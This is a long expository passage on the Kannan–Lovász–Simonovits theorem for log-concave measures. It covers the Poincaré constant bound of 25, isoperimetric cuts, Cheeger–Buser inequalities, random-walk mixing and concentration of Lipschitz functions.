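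Now suppose that ‖J‖² were more than 24. Choose a field f of size one with ‖J*f‖² > 24, apply J* again and again, and let u_m be the squared size after m applications. Write r_m = u_m/u_(m−1) for the growth factor, and p_m for the squared size of J_c* applied to the m-th field. The comparison together with Cauchy–Schwarz gives

r_(m+1) ≥ r_m + a·r_m² − p_m/u_m.

The growth factor starts above 24 and can fall only through the last term. The bounds on the Appell polynomials limit the growth of p_m to a factor of 22.3 per step. The margin between 22.3 and 24 absorbs the losses in the early steps, so u_m keeps growing faster than p_m, and p_m/u_m tends to zero. From some point on, r_m rises by at least a fixed positive amount at every step, so it would grow without bound. But r_m can never exceed ‖J‖², which the curvature a keeps finite. This contradiction shows that ‖J‖² ≤ 24, and so C_P ≤ 25.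 The number 24 does not depend on a, so letting a tend to zero extends the bound to every isotropic log-concave measure.

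## How large can the Poincaré constant of a log-concave measure be?

The bound C_P ≤ 25 is about isotropic measures, and most measures that come up in practice are not isotropic. Removing that condition takes only a few lines. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a log-concave measure μ, and let ‖Σ‖ be its largest eigenvalue, which is the largest variance that X has in any direction. Then

‖Σ‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ 25·‖Σ‖.

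Bizeul and colleagues state the KLS theorem in this form too, with an unspecified universal constant in place of 25.

The left-hand inequality comes from linear functions and doesn't need log-concavity. For a unit vector θ, the function f(x) = ⟨x, θ⟩ has a gradient of length one everywhere and variance ⟨Σθ, θ⟩, so the Poincaré inequality gives ⟨Σθ, θ⟩ ≤ C_P(μ). Choosing θ to be the direction in which X varies most gives ‖Σ‖ ≤ C_P(μ).

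For the right-hand inequality, write X = Σ^(1/2)Y + b, where b is the mean of X and Y is isotropic. (If Σ has a zero eigenvalue, μ sits inside a lower-dimensional flat space, and the argument works there.) Affine maps preserve log-concavity, so the KLS theorem applies to Y. Given a function f, let g(y) = f(Σ^(1/2)y + b). Then g(Y) and f(X) are the same random number. By the chain rule the gradient of g is Σ^(1/2) times the gradient of f, and its square is therefore at most ‖Σ‖ times as large. Putting these together,

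Var f(X) = Var g(Y) ≤ 25·E|∇g(Y)|² ≤ 25·‖Σ‖·E|∇f(X)|².

The general rule behind this step is that a map stretching distances by a factor of at most L raises the Poincaré constant by a factor of at most L² (Power 2026, *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*).

Finding C_P exactly requires solving a partial differential equation in n variables, which is infeasible for most bodies. The norm ‖Σ‖ is easier to find because it is the largest eigenvalue of an n-by-n matrix that one can estimate from random samples. By the theorem, the two numbers are within a factor of 25 of each other, so corners, spikes and flat faces can affect C_P only within that factor.

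### The gap as a rate of diffusion

For the uniform measure on a convex body K, the function V is constant inside K, and the Laplace operator of μ is −Δ. The Neumann boundary condition requires f to have zero slope in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of K. The spectral gap 1/C_P is the smallest λ > 0 for which −Δf = λf has a nonzero solution satisfying this condition. This eigenvalue lies between 1/(25‖Σ‖) and 1/‖Σ‖ by KLS.

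The Neumann condition describes a perfectly insulated container. If u is the temperature inside it, heat spreads according to ∂u/∂t = Δu, and an integration by parts gives

d/dt Var u = −2·E|∇u|² ≤ −(2/C_P)·Var u.

The variance of the temperature therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t/C_P). In an isotropic convex body of any dimension, it at least halves every 8.7 units of time.

A general log-concave measure has a similar process, the Langevin diffusion

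dX_t = −∇V(X_t) dt + √2 dW_t.

The Langevin diffusion describes a particle that drifts downhill on the graph of V while Brownian motion pushes it randomly, and in the long run its position has distribution μ. Let ρ_t be the density of the particle's distribution at time t relative to μ. The variance of ρ_t under μ, called the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the particle is from equilibrium, and it shrinks at the same rate e^(−2t/C_P). In Power's reading of KLS, the only structural obstacle to reaching equilibrium is having to travel along the long directions of the measure.

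However, a dimension-free rate does not guarantee a waiting time independent of n. Power notes that in typical high-dimensional problems the initial chi-squared divergence can be exponential in n. If it starts at e^n, the bound of 25 guarantees only that it falls to 1 within 12.5n units of time.

### Diameter and covariance

The oldest bounds of this kind use the diameter of the body. Klartag and Lehec (2024), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, adapt Poincaré's original argument from the 1890s, which bounds C_P by the squared diameter times a factor of order 3^n/n. In 1960 Lawrence Payne and Hans Weinberger removed the dimension from that factor entirely and found its best possible value:

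C_P ≤ diam(K)²/π².

An interval of length L attains this bound. The function f(x) = cos(πx/L) has zero slope at both ends of [0, L] and satisfies −f″ = (π/L)²f. Since (π/L)² is the smallest positive eigenvalue under these boundary conditions, C_P = L²/π². A uniformly random point in the interval has variance L²/12, so the Poincaré constant is 12/π², or about 1.22, times the variance.

Going from the interval to the cube requires a fact about independent coordinates. The variance of f(X_1, …, X_n) is at most the sum, over all i, of the average variance that f has when only X_i varies. Applying the one-dimensional Poincaré inequality to each term and adding up the squared partial derivatives shows that the Poincaré constant of a product measure is the largest of the constants of its factors. The isotropic cube has side 2√3, so

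C_P = (2√3)²/π² = 12/π² in every dimension.

The cube [−√3, √3]ⁿ has squared diameter 12n, so the Payne–Weinberger inequality bounds the Poincaré constant of its uniform measure by 12n/π². In 10,000 dimensions this bound is about 12,160, while the true value is about 1.22, as in every other dimension.

The isotropic Euclidean ball behaves similarly. Its diameter bound is 4(n+2)/π², but Klartag and Lehec note that its Poincaré constant can be expressed through Bessel functions and is of the order of a universal constant. They also cite Szegő and Weinberger's theorem that the ball has the smallest Poincaré constant among all domains of a given volume.

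The diameter bound is much weaker for the simplex. In isotropic position, the simplex has squared diameter 2(n+1)(n+2), which is of order n² rather than n. KLS uses the covariance, which depends on how the volume is distributed rather than on where the vertices are. In 10,000 dimensions, Payne and Weinberger's bound is about 20 million and the KLS bound is 25.

A box shows what happens without isotropy. If its sides are ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n, then Σ is diagonal with entries ℓ_i²/12, and the product rule gives C_P = ℓ²/π², where ℓ is the longest side. Suppose a box in 10,000 dimensions has one side of length 10 and 9,999 sides of length 1. Then:

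- the largest variance, ‖Σ‖, is 100/12, or about 8.3;
- the Poincaré constant is 100/π², or about 10.1;
- the KLS upper bound is 25·‖Σ‖, or about 208;
- the Payne–Weinberger bound is 10,099/π², or about 1,023.

The slowest mode is cos(πx_1/10), which varies only along the long side. Heat evens out across the short sides a hundred times faster than along the long side. If the long side had length 1,000, it would account for nearly all of the diameter, and the Payne–Weinberger bound would be only 1% too high.

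The older Payne–Weinberger bound is also better in low dimensions, because 25 is a large constant. It is smaller whenever the squared diameter is below 25π²·‖Σ‖, or about 247·‖Σ‖. This holds for the cube up to dimension 20 and for the regular simplex up to dimension 9.

### Curvature

Herm Brascamp and Elliott Lieb took a different approach in the 1970s. Their inequality uses the Hessian ∇²V, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply V curves in each direction:

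Var f ≤ E⟨(∇²V)^(−1)∇f, ∇f⟩.

If V has curvature at least a > 0 in every direction, then C_P ≤ 1/a. For the standard Gaussian, a = 1 and the bound is exact in every dimension. But V is constant for the uniform measure on a convex body and linear for a product of exponentials, so in both cases its Hessian is zero and the inequality gives no bound. These measures still have finite Poincaré constants. As *On the Poincaré constant of log-concave measures* (2018) recounts, Bobkov proved in 1999 that every log-concave measure does.

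Power describes a theorem of Laurent Veysseire that bounds C_P by the average of 1/ρ(X) when V has curvature at least ρ(x) > 0 at each point x. A small region of low curvature therefore need not make the bound useless, though a region where V is completely flat still does.

Klartag's 2023 paper contains an inequality halfway between the curvature bound and KLS, and its proof is short. Let f be the slowest mode, with mean zero and variance one, and let λ = 1/C_P. An identity due to Bochner, which comes from integrating by parts twice, gives

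λ² = E⟨∇²V ∇f, ∇f⟩ + E|∇²f|².

The first term on the right is at least aλ. Applying the Poincaré inequality to each partial derivative of f shows that the second is at least λ(λ − |E∇f|²). Rearranging gives |E∇f|² ≥ a, so the slowest mode has an overall slope in some direction. Another integration by parts gives E∇f = λ·E[f(X)(X − EX)], and by Cauchy–Schwarz the length of this vector is at most λ√‖Σ‖. Combining the two estimates,

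C_P ≤ √(‖Σ‖/a).

Klartag's bound is the geometric mean of ‖Σ‖ and the Brascamp–Lieb bound 1/a. For an isotropic measure with a = 1/100, Brascamp–Lieb gives 100, Klartag's inequality gives 10 and KLS gives 25. With a = 1/10,000, the three bounds are 10,000, 100 and 25. The KLS bound is the smallest once a drops below 1/625, and it is the only one that stays bounded as a tends to zero. For an isotropic measure, a can never exceed 1. *Improved Bounds for the Entropic Central Limit Theorem in the Log-Concave Case* (2026) derives this from Brascamp–Lieb, and it also follows from combining 1 ≤ C_P with C_P ≤ 1/a.

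### The best constant

We write C* for the supremum of C_P over all isotropic log-concave measures in all dimensions. It is the smallest number that could replace 25 in the two-sided estimate. We know that 4 ≤ C* ≤ 25.

The lower bound comes from the centred exponential. A shift doesn't affect the Poincaré constant, so one can work with the density e^(−y) for y ≥ 0. Take f(y) = e^(ay) with 0 < a < 1/2. The mean of f is 1/(1−a) and the mean of f² is 1/(1−2a), so

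Var f = 1/(1−2a) − 1/(1−a)² = a²/((1−2a)(1−a)²).

The mean of (f′)² is a²/(1−2a). Dividing,

Var f / E(f′)² = 1/(1−a)².

When a is close to zero, f is nearly linear and the ratio is close to 1. As a approaches 1/2, the ratio approaches 4 but does not reach it, because e^(y/2) has infinite variance.

No function on the exponential distribution does better. Subtract a constant from f so that f(0) = 0. Integrating by parts and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

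E f² = 2·E[f f′] ≤ 2·√(E f² · E(f′)²),

and therefore Var f ≤ E f² ≤ 4·E(f′)². So the Poincaré constant is exactly 4, and the product rule extends this to n independent copies.

The two-sided exponential, with density e^(−|x|)/2, is less extreme. *A note on spectral gap and weighted Poincaré inequalities* (2014) gives its spectral gap as 1/4, so its Poincaré constant is also 4. But its variance is 2, so rescaling to variance one reduces the constant to 2. A product of these rescaled distributions is unconditional, so the constant in the theorem of Mikulincer and Zadik must be at least 2.

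| Isotropic measure | Poincaré constant | Payne–Weinberger bound | Brascamp–Lieb bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | none | 1 |
| Euclidean ball | bounded in every dimension | 4(n+2)/π² | none |
| Cube | 12/π² ≈ 1.22 | 12n/π² | none |
| Product of two-sided exponentials | 2 | none | none |
| Product of centred exponentials | 4 | none | none |
| Regular simplex | at most 25; limit at least 4 as n grows | 2(n+1)(n+2)/π² | none |

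The entry for the simplex follows from the exponential. Let t be the height of a random point above one face of the simplex, as a fraction of the total height. The density of t is n(1−t)^(n−1), which approaches an exponential density as n grows, once rescaled to variance one. For large n, a function of the height alone therefore has almost the same ratio of variance to mean squared slope as the matching function on the exponential distribution. The Poincaré constant of the isotropic simplex thus eventually exceeds any number below 4, so restricting the theorem to convex bodies would not allow a constant below 4 either.

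Low-degree polynomials don't reveal the full size of the constant. Linear functions have a ratio of 1 and quadratic forms, by Letwin's inequality, at most 2, but mixing the two can do better. On the centred exponential X, whose second, third and fourth moments are 1, 2 and 9, the function x² + bx has the ratio

(8 + 4b + b²)/(4 + b²).

This is 2 when b = 0 and reaches its maximum of (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62, when b = √5 − 1. Expanding in Laguerre polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the exponential distribution, shows that the best ratio among polynomials of degree at most d is 4cos²(π/(2d+1)). This is about 3.25 for d = 3 and 3.91 for d = 10, and it approaches 4 as d grows without reaching it.

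For the Gaussian, by contrast, only low-degree polynomials come close to the worst case, because a polynomial that contains only terms of degree d in the Hermite expansion has a ratio of 1/d. Klartag and Lehec compare this with the measure on the plane whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|), where the exponential tails allow complicated functions to have ratios almost as large as those of simple ones. After the measure is rescaled to be isotropic, their calculation gives a ratio of (2 + 1/k)/3 for the real part of z^k, where z is a point in the plane treated as a complex number. Even for k = 1,000 this is about two-thirds of the ratio for a linear function, whereas the same function has a ratio of 1/1,000 on the Gaussian.

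The only small explicit upper bound from the October proofs is 25. Tracking the constants through the proof by Bizeul and colleagues would give a bound above 28,000. In November 2026, Power still cited 25 as the available value.

Refining the argument of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan could lower the bound of 25, but reaching 4 would require changing the first step, the inequality C_P ≤ 1 + ‖J‖². For the exponential distribution, ‖J‖² is at least 4, so this step cannot give a universal bound below 5. Most of the gap between 5 and 25 comes from the estimates for Appell polynomials of degree three and higher.

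The product of centred exponentials is the natural candidate for the worst measure, since it attains the maximum for quadratic forms. If it is also the worst for all functions, then C* = 4. The evidence is weak, because the sharp inequality covers only quadratic forms, and the functions that bring the exponential's ratio close to 4 are far from quadratic.

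## Can a curved cut beat a flat one?

The original question of 1995 was about flat cuts. A flat cut runs along a hyperplane and divides space into two half-spaces. Let h_flat(μ) be the least ratio of boundary measure to smaller mass over flat cuts only, so that h_flat is at least h. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that

h_flat(μ) ≤ C · h(μ)

for every log-concave μ, isotropic or not, in every dimension. The bound C_P ≤ 25 implies that C = 12.6 is enough, and an example built from exponential distributions shows that C must be at least 1.44.

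### Why flat cuts are easy

For a flat cut along the hyperplane ⟨x, θ⟩ = t, where θ is a unit vector, the mass on each side depends only on the distribution of ⟨X, θ⟩, and the boundary measure is the density of ⟨X, θ⟩ at t. Lee and Vempala (2018) point out in *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* that every flat cut therefore reduces to a question about a log-concave density on the line, because projections preserve log-concavity.

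Let I(p) be the value of this density at the point with mass p to its left. Klartag and Lehec present Bobkov's criterion that a density on the line is log-concave exactly when I is a concave function of p. Because I is concave, I(p)/p never increases as p rises towards 1/2, and I(p)/(1−p) never increases as p falls towards 1/2. Among cuts perpendicular to θ, the one through the median therefore has the smallest ratio, 2·I(1/2).

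The variance determines this number up to a small factor. The graph of I lies above a tent with its peak at the median value and its feet at p = 0 and p = 1, and below some straight line through the same peak. A higher graph means a more tightly packed distribution and so a smaller variance. The tent corresponds to the two-sided exponential distribution, with variance 1/(2·I(1/2)²). Among the straight lines the horizontal one gives the smallest variance, 1/(12·I(1/2)²), and it corresponds to the uniform distribution. If ⟨X, θ⟩ has standard deviation σ, then

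1/(√3·σ) ≤ 2·I(1/2) ≤ √2/σ.

In isotropic position, the best flat cut in any direction therefore has a ratio between 0.58 and 1.41. For a general log-concave measure, cutting across the direction of largest variance gives h_flat ≤ √2/√‖Σ‖.

### The cube

A three-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 can be halved in several ways. A flat cut parallel to a face has area 1, and a flat cut perpendicular to the long diagonal is a hexagon of area 1.30. A quarter of a cylinder around one edge has area 1.25, and an eighth of a sphere around one corner has area 1.52. The cut parallel to a face is the smallest of these four, and Lee and Vempala note that a half-space gives the minimum ratio for the unit cube in every dimension. That ratio is the cut's area, 1, divided by the volume on one side, 1/2, which gives 2. For the isotropic cube it is 0.58, as before, the lowest value a flat cut can have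 in isotropic position.

The answer changes if we only want to cut off a tenth of the cube. A cut parallel to a face still has area 1, while a flat cut across a corner has area 0.62 and a piece of a sphere around the corner has area 0.52. The curved cut has less area because it makes better use of the cube's outer walls, which don't count toward the total. It doesn't affect h, because its ratio of area to volume cut off is 0.52/0.1 = 5.2, much larger than 2.

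According to Lee and Vempala, the best sets are hard to describe in general because of this trade-off between keeping the cutting surface small and using the outer wall, whose area isn't counted. The exact best sets are known for only a few measures. For the Gaussian, half-spaces are optimal in every dimension, with h = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

### A curved cut that wins

The product of exponentials, with independent coordinates Y_1, …, Y_n of mean one, has a curved cut that is better than every flat one. Fix a number a between 0 and 1/2, let g(y) = e^(ay), and cut along the surface on which

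S = g(Y_1) + … + g(Y_n)

equals its median. For large n the sum S is nearly Gaussian with variance n·Var g, so its density at the median is about 1/√(2πn·Var g). The slope of S at a typical point is about √(n·E(g′)²). A thin layer around the surface covers a range of values of S equal to its thickness times this slope, so the boundary measure is the density times the slope. The number n cancels. Dividing by the mass 1/2 and using the earlier calculation that Var g/E(g′)² = 1/(1−a)², we get the ratio

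√(2/π)·(1 − a).

When a is close to zero, the surface is almost a hyperplane perpendicular to the main diagonal, and the ratio is about 0.80. At a = 0.4 the ratio is 0.48, which is below the minimum of 0.58 for flat cuts. As a approaches 1/2, the ratio approaches 0.40. Dividing 0.58 by 0.40 gives the lower bound of 1.44 on C.

Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits reduced curved cuts to one dimension too. Their localization lemma shows that if an inequality of this type fails in n dimensions, it also fails on some very thin truncated cone, called a needle. It is then enough to prove the inequality on needles, which is a one-dimensional problem. But you can't choose the needle, and in an isotropic body it can be about √n long, so their bound on h was of order 1/√n.

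### From functions to cuts

The October proofs bound the Poincaré constant, so they need a way to get from functions back to cuts. Jeff Cheeger's inequality of 1970 goes in the opposite direction and holds for every measure, log-concave or not:

1/C_P ≥ h²/4.

For the proof, shift f so that its median is zero, and let f₊ be f where f is positive and zero elsewhere. Each set on which f₊² exceeds a given level has mass at most 1/2, so its boundary measure is at least h times its mass. Adding up over all levels gives E|∇(f₊²)| ≥ h·E f₊². The gradient of f₊² is 2f₊∇f₊, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives

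h·E f₊² ≤ 2·√(E f₊² · E|∇f₊|²),

and hence E f₊² ≤ (4/h²)·E|∇f₊|². The same argument works where f is negative, and the sum of the two bounds is Cheeger's inequality.

The reverse inequality needs log-concavity. De Ponti and Mondino trace the history of its constants in *Sharp Cheeger-Buser type inequalities in RCD(K,∞) spaces* (2019). In 1982 Peter Buser proved 1/C_P ≤ 10h² for compact curved spaces without negative curvature. In 2004 Michel Ledoux proved a version that does not depend on dimension, even with some negative curvature. When there is no negative curvature, his bound is 36h². De Ponti and Mondino lowered the constant to π in a setting that includes all log-concave measures.

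Their proof, which refines Ledoux's, follows the flow of heat. Let A be a region of mass p ≤ 1/2. Heat A to temperature 1, leave the rest at 0, and let the heat spread for a time t. For a log-concave measure, the amount of heat that has left A by then is at most

√(t/π) · (boundary measure of A).

This is exactly the amount of heat that would cross an equal area of an infinite flat wall in empty space. The spectral gap λ = 1/C_P evens out the temperature, so the heat that has left by time t is at least p(1−p)(1 − e^(−λt)). The boundary must therefore be large enough to let that much heat through. Choosing t = 1.26/λ gives the best bound, h ≥ 0.565·√λ, slightly stronger than λ ≤ πh².

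Log-concavity limits the leak. Klartag and Lehec explain this with two particles that start at neighbouring points x and y and follow the Langevin diffusion, with the random pushes on one mirroring those on the other. Because V is convex, the drift never moves the particles farther apart, so they meet at least as soon as they would without the drift. The temperature at x is the average initial temperature over the places where a particle from x can end up. Once the particles have met they can move together, so only the cases in which they haven't met contribute to the temperature difference between x and y. This bounds the slope of the temperature, and integration by parts then gives a bound on the leak.

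With C_P ≤ 25, the inequality gives every isotropic log-concave measure

h ≥ 1/(5√π) ≈ 0.113, or ψ_n ≤ 8.9.

Without isotropy, the bound is h ≥ 0.113/√‖Σ‖. Since h_flat is at most √2/√‖Σ‖, the isoperimetric ratio of the best flat cut is at most 5√(2π), or about 12.5, times that of the best cut of any shape. If the best constant in the Poincaré inequality turned out to be 4, this factor would drop to about 5.

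How much the conversion loses varies from example to example. The two inequalities place λ/h² between 1/4 and π, and the examples below, all with variance one in every direction, cover most of that interval.

| Measure | h | λ = 1/C_P | λ/h² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, any dimension | 0.58 | 0.82 | 2.47 |
| Gaussian, any dimension | 0.80 | 1 | 1.57 |
| One-sided exponential on the line | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
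| Two-sided exponential on the line | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both exponentials attain Cheeger's constant exactly. The cube comes fairly close to the other end, so a better general inequality between λ and h could only slightly improve the bound of 0.113.

### What goes wrong without convexity

Two unit squares joined by a corridor of length 1 and width 0.01 form a dumbbell. A cut across the corridor has length 0.01 and leaves an area of about 1 on each side, so h is about 0.01. The variance along the dumbbell is about 1.08, and for a log-concave measure with that variance, no flat cut has a ratio below 0.55. This bound doesn't apply to the dumbbell because its projection onto the long axis has two peaks with a deep dip between them, which no log-concave density has.

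The dumbbell also violates the reverse inequality. Heat passes slowly between the squares, but λ is still about 0.02, while πh² is only about 0.0003. Heat flow through a flat wall in empty space weakens as the temperature near the wall evens out. In the dumbbell, the large squares keep the ends of the corridor at nearly constant temperatures for a long time, so heat keeps crossing at a steady rate and the total soon exceeds the bound for a flat wall.

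The best cut of this dumbbell is flat, so the dumbbell does not contradict the 1995 inequality itself. Wrapping one half around the other gives a counterexample. A disc of radius 1 sits inside a ring of the same area, and a strip 0.01 wide bridges the gap of 0.1 between them. A cut across the strip separates the disc from the ring and has length 0.01. A straight line that halves the region has to pass through both the disc and the ring, and it cuts a length of about 2.77, or 277 times as much. Narrowing the strip makes this factor as large as you like.

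### Random walks and volume

The ball walk led Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits to their conjecture. At each step, this random walk proposes a random point in a small ball around its current position and moves there if the point lies in the body. Its speed depends on its conductance. A walk at a random point of a region S has some probability of leaving S in one step, and the conductance is the smallest such probability over all regions with at most half the body's volume. In an isotropic body, the steps have length about 1/√n, and two points must be within about 1/n of each other for the distributions of their next steps to overlap substantially. The conductance is therefore at least of order h/n. The number of steps needed to get close to the uniform distribution is at most of order one over the conductance squared, up to logarithmic factors, so n²/h² steps are enough up to such factors. This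 bound assumes a warm start, meaning that the starting point's density is at most M times the uniform density for some moderate M.

The original bound on h gave about n³ steps, and Lee and Vempala's 2016 bound gave n^2.5. By the summer of 2026 the count was n²·√(log n), and the KLS theorem makes it n², apart from other logarithmic factors. Lee and Vempala note that n² is the best possible for the isotropic cube. One example is hit-and-run, a walk that picks a random line through the current point and jumps to a random place on it inside the body. In August, Ruizhe Zhang (2026) proved in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* that this walk gets within ε of the uniform distribution in at most on the order of n²·ψ_n²·log³(M/ε) steps. Letwin's bound made this n²·√(log n)·log³(M/ε), and the KLS theorem removes the factor √(log n). In a million dimensions that factor is 3.7, so the gain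 is mostly theoretical.

KLS does not provide the warm start. A walk that begins near a corner can waste a huge number of proposals on points outside the body. In *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* (2016), Lee and Vempala say a bad start adds a factor of n to the running time. Better algorithms begin with a narrow Gaussian and widen it in stages, so that each stage is a warm start for the next. In *Thin-Shell Stability of Gaussian Cooling* (2026), Kook and Vempala reduced the total number of queries for a nearly isotropic measure from about n^2.75 to n^2.5, where each query returns the value of V at one point. KLS wouldn't have helped them much, because the largest variance, and with it the Poincaré constant, can grow at intermediate stages even when the final measure is isotropic. Instead, they showed that the variance of |X|² stays under control throughout, which allows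 the Gaussian to widen faster.

Volume computation also requires first putting the body in nearly isotropic position, a step known as rounding. The algorithm in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020) computes the volume to relative error ε with about n^3.5·ψ_n² + n³/ε² queries, each of which tests whether a point lies in the body. The first term comes from the rounding. KLS makes ψ_n² a constant but doesn't change the exponent 3.5. The second term comes from an algorithm in *Gaussian Cooling* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) for bodies that are already well rounded. KLS doesn't affect this term, because the algorithm samples from Gaussians restricted to the body, and the curvature of the Gaussian factor already guarantees a good isoperimetric constant.

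## How tightly do Lipschitz functions concentrate?

Let X be a random point from an isotropic log-concave measure in any dimension, and let f be a 1-Lipschitz function. Then

P(|f(X) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−0.138t) for every t > 0.

This is the concentration form of the KLS theorem with an explicit rate, and it follows from C_P ≤ 25. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of f by 25, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of at least t by 25/t². Applying the Poincaré inequality to exponentials of f as well gives exponential decay.

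### From variance to exponential tails

Bizeul (2023), in *On the Log-Sobolev Constant of Log-Concave Vectors*, credits Mikhail Gromov and Vitali Milman with first observing that a Poincaré inequality implies exponential concentration. The argument works for any measure with a finite Poincaré constant. Subtract a constant from f so that its mean is zero, and let M(s) be the mean of e^(sf). The function e^(sf/2) has variance M(s) − M(s/2)², and its slope is at most (s/2)·e^(sf/2). The Poincaré inequality therefore gives

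M(s) − M(s/2)² ≤ C_P·(s²/4)·M(s),

and, as long as s < 2/√C_P,

M(s) ≤ M(s/2)² / (1 − C_P s²/4).

The same inequality bounds M(s/2) in terms of M(s/4), and so on. After k steps the remaining factor is M(s/2^k) raised to the power 2^k, which tends to one because f has mean zero. (If f is unbounded, one first cuts it off at a large height and then lets the height grow.) For s = 1/√C_P the denominators multiply up to

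(1 − 1/4)^(−1) · (1 − 1/16)^(−2) · (1 − 1/64)^(−4) · … ≈ 1.72.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that f(X) exceeds its mean by t or more is at most e^(−st)·M(s), so

P(f(X) − E f ≥ t) ≤ 1.72·e^(−t/√C_P).

Textbooks usually have 3 in place of 1.72. With C_P ≤ 25 the bound is 1.72·e^(−t/5), and applying it to −f gives the same bound for the other tail. The two-sided bound at the start of the section combines these estimates with Chebyshev's inequality, which is better for small t. Bizeul quotes a two-sided bound that, with C_P as defined here, is 2e^(−t/(3√C_P)). For C_P = 25 its rate is 1/15, about half of 0.138.

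A larger s gives faster decay but a larger constant in front. Taking s = 1.8/√C_P gives 12.5·e^(−0.36t) for each tail, which is better once t is above about 12. On the isotropic simplex in 10,000 dimensions, the probability that a 1-Lipschitz function differs from its mean by 100 or more is therefore below 10^(−14). The bounds are useless for t below 5, because a standard deviation of 5 already allows deviations of that size.

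The argument gives any rate below 2/√C_P. No argument that uses only C_P could guarantee a faster rate than 2/√C_P, because the exponential distribution has C_P = 4 and its upper tail decays like e^(−t), which is a rate of 2/√4 = 1. Any further improvement for isotropic log-concave measures has to come from lowering the constant 25.

### Distances, norms and maxima

The distance from x to a set A is a 1-Lipschitz function of x. Suppose A contains half the mass. The distance is then zero with probability at least 1/2, which forces its mean to be no larger than its standard deviation, and so at most 5. By the one-sided bound,

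P(the distance from X to A is at least 5 + t) ≤ 12.5·e^(−0.36t).

In 10,000 dimensions, two independent random points are typically about 141 apart. But if we take any region with half of the measure and add everything within distance 50 of it, only about one random point in a million is left out. The region's shape doesn't matter, because the argument uses only its mass.

Small sets are close to most points too. Suppose A has mass 10^(−6), so that a million random points would hit it about once, and let m be the average distance from X to A. When X lands in A, the distance is 0, which is m below its mean. Therefore 10^(−6) ≤ 12.5·e^(−0.36m), which gives m ≤ 46.

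The largest coordinate, max x_i, is also 1-Lipschitz, so its standard deviation is at most 5 even when there are a million coordinates. The theorem doesn't determine its mean, which depends heavily on the measure. For a million independent standard Gaussians, the maximum has mean about 4.9 and standard deviation about 0.25. For a million centred exponentials, it has mean 13.4 and standard deviation 1.28.

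For a general norm N, let L be its largest value on the unit sphere. Then N/L is 1-Lipschitz, so the variance of N(X) is at most 25L². For example, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates has L = √n. On the isotropic cube in 10,000 dimensions, its mean is about 8,660 and KLS bounds its standard deviation by 500, although the true value is 50 because the coordinates are independent. Now suppose X has a million coordinates, arranged in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, and let N be the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. Here L = 1, so the standard deviation is at most 5, while N(X) is typically at least 30 or so. This bound holds however the entries depend on one another, as long as X is log-concave and isotropic.

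For norms there is now a complementary result with a different proof. Haozhou Zhang (2026), in *Weak and Strong Moments of Log-Concave Measures*, compares N(X) with the linear functions u that satisfy |u(x)| ≤ N(x) everywhere. Let s_p be the largest value of (E|u(X)|^p)^(1/p) among them. Then

(E N(X)^p)^(1/p) ≤ E N(X) + (2 + 2e)·s_p

for every log-concave X and every p ≥ 1, which settles a conjecture that Rafał Latała made in 2011. It follows that once t is at least 16 times the mean of N(X), the probability that N(X) exceeds t is no larger than the greatest probability that one of these linear functions exceeds t/8. If the linear functions have Gaussian tails, so does the norm, which KLS alone cannot show.

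KLS gives a better bound near the mean. With p = 2, Zhang's inequality bounds the variance of N(X) by about 15·s_2·E N(X) + 55·s_2². In isotropic position s_2 equals L, so this bound grows with E N(X), while the KLS bound of 25L² does not.

### What was known before October

Every earlier bound on ψ_n also gave a concentration inequality, with a tail of the form 2e^(−ct/ψ_n). The bound known in 1995 showed that deviations much larger than √n are unlikely, and by July 2026 Letwin had lowered that threshold to order (log n)^(1/4).

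These inequalities understate what researchers knew about very large deviations. Lee and Vempala had proved a bound of the form

P(|f(X) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−ct²/(t + √n)).

If t is at least √n, the exponent is at least ct/2, so the tail already decays exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. The dimension matters only for smaller t. Bizeul later found a sharper estimate of this two-level kind. In *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*, Li and Zadik (2026) combine it with Chen's bound on ψ_n to lower the threshold below any fixed power of n. The KLS theorem adds the range of moderate deviations, from a constant up to that threshold. Most of the fluctuation of f occurs in this range, so the older tail bounds could not give a dimension-free variance bound.

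### From weak concentration back to the Poincaré inequality

Emanuel Milman proved a converse in 2009. For log-concave measures, a much weaker form of concentration already implies a Poincaré inequality. Suppose there is a distance r such that every 1-Lipschitz function f is within r of some number (which may depend on f) with probability at least 3/4. Nothing is assumed about larger deviations. Then

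C_P(μ) ≤ 415·r².

The heat flow from the last section gives a short proof, in the style of Ledoux's work. Start with a region A of mass 1/2 at temperature 1 and the rest at 0, and let u be the temperature after a time t. Because μ is log-concave, the slope of u is at most 1/(2√(πt)) everywhere. By assumption, u is then within r/(2√(πt)) of some number m with probability at least 3/4. Elsewhere it differs from m by at most 1, since temperatures stay between 0 and 1. So

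E|u − m| ≤ r/(2√(πt)) + 1/4.

If the temperature were exactly constant, A would have lost half of its initial heat of 1/2. In general the heat that has left A is at least

1/4 − ½·E|u − m| ≥ 1/8 − r/(4√(πt)).

Choosing t so that √(πt) = 4r makes the right side 1/16. The heat that has left is also at most √(t/π) times the boundary measure of A, so the boundary measure is at least π/(64r). For a log-concave measure, the least boundary measure of a region of mass p is a concave function of p, as it was for densities on the line. Among regions of mass at most 1/2, the ratio of boundary measure to mass is therefore smallest at mass 1/2, which gives h ≥ π/(32r). Cheeger's inequality then gives the bound on C_P.

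Combining this result with the argument for exponential tails turns a statement about one distance r and one probability, 3/4, into a tail bound of 2e^(−0.034t/r) for all t. Any probability above 1/2 also works, with different constants. So before October, one could have proved KLS by showing that 1-Lipschitz functions on isotropic log-concave measures usually stay within a constant of their medians.

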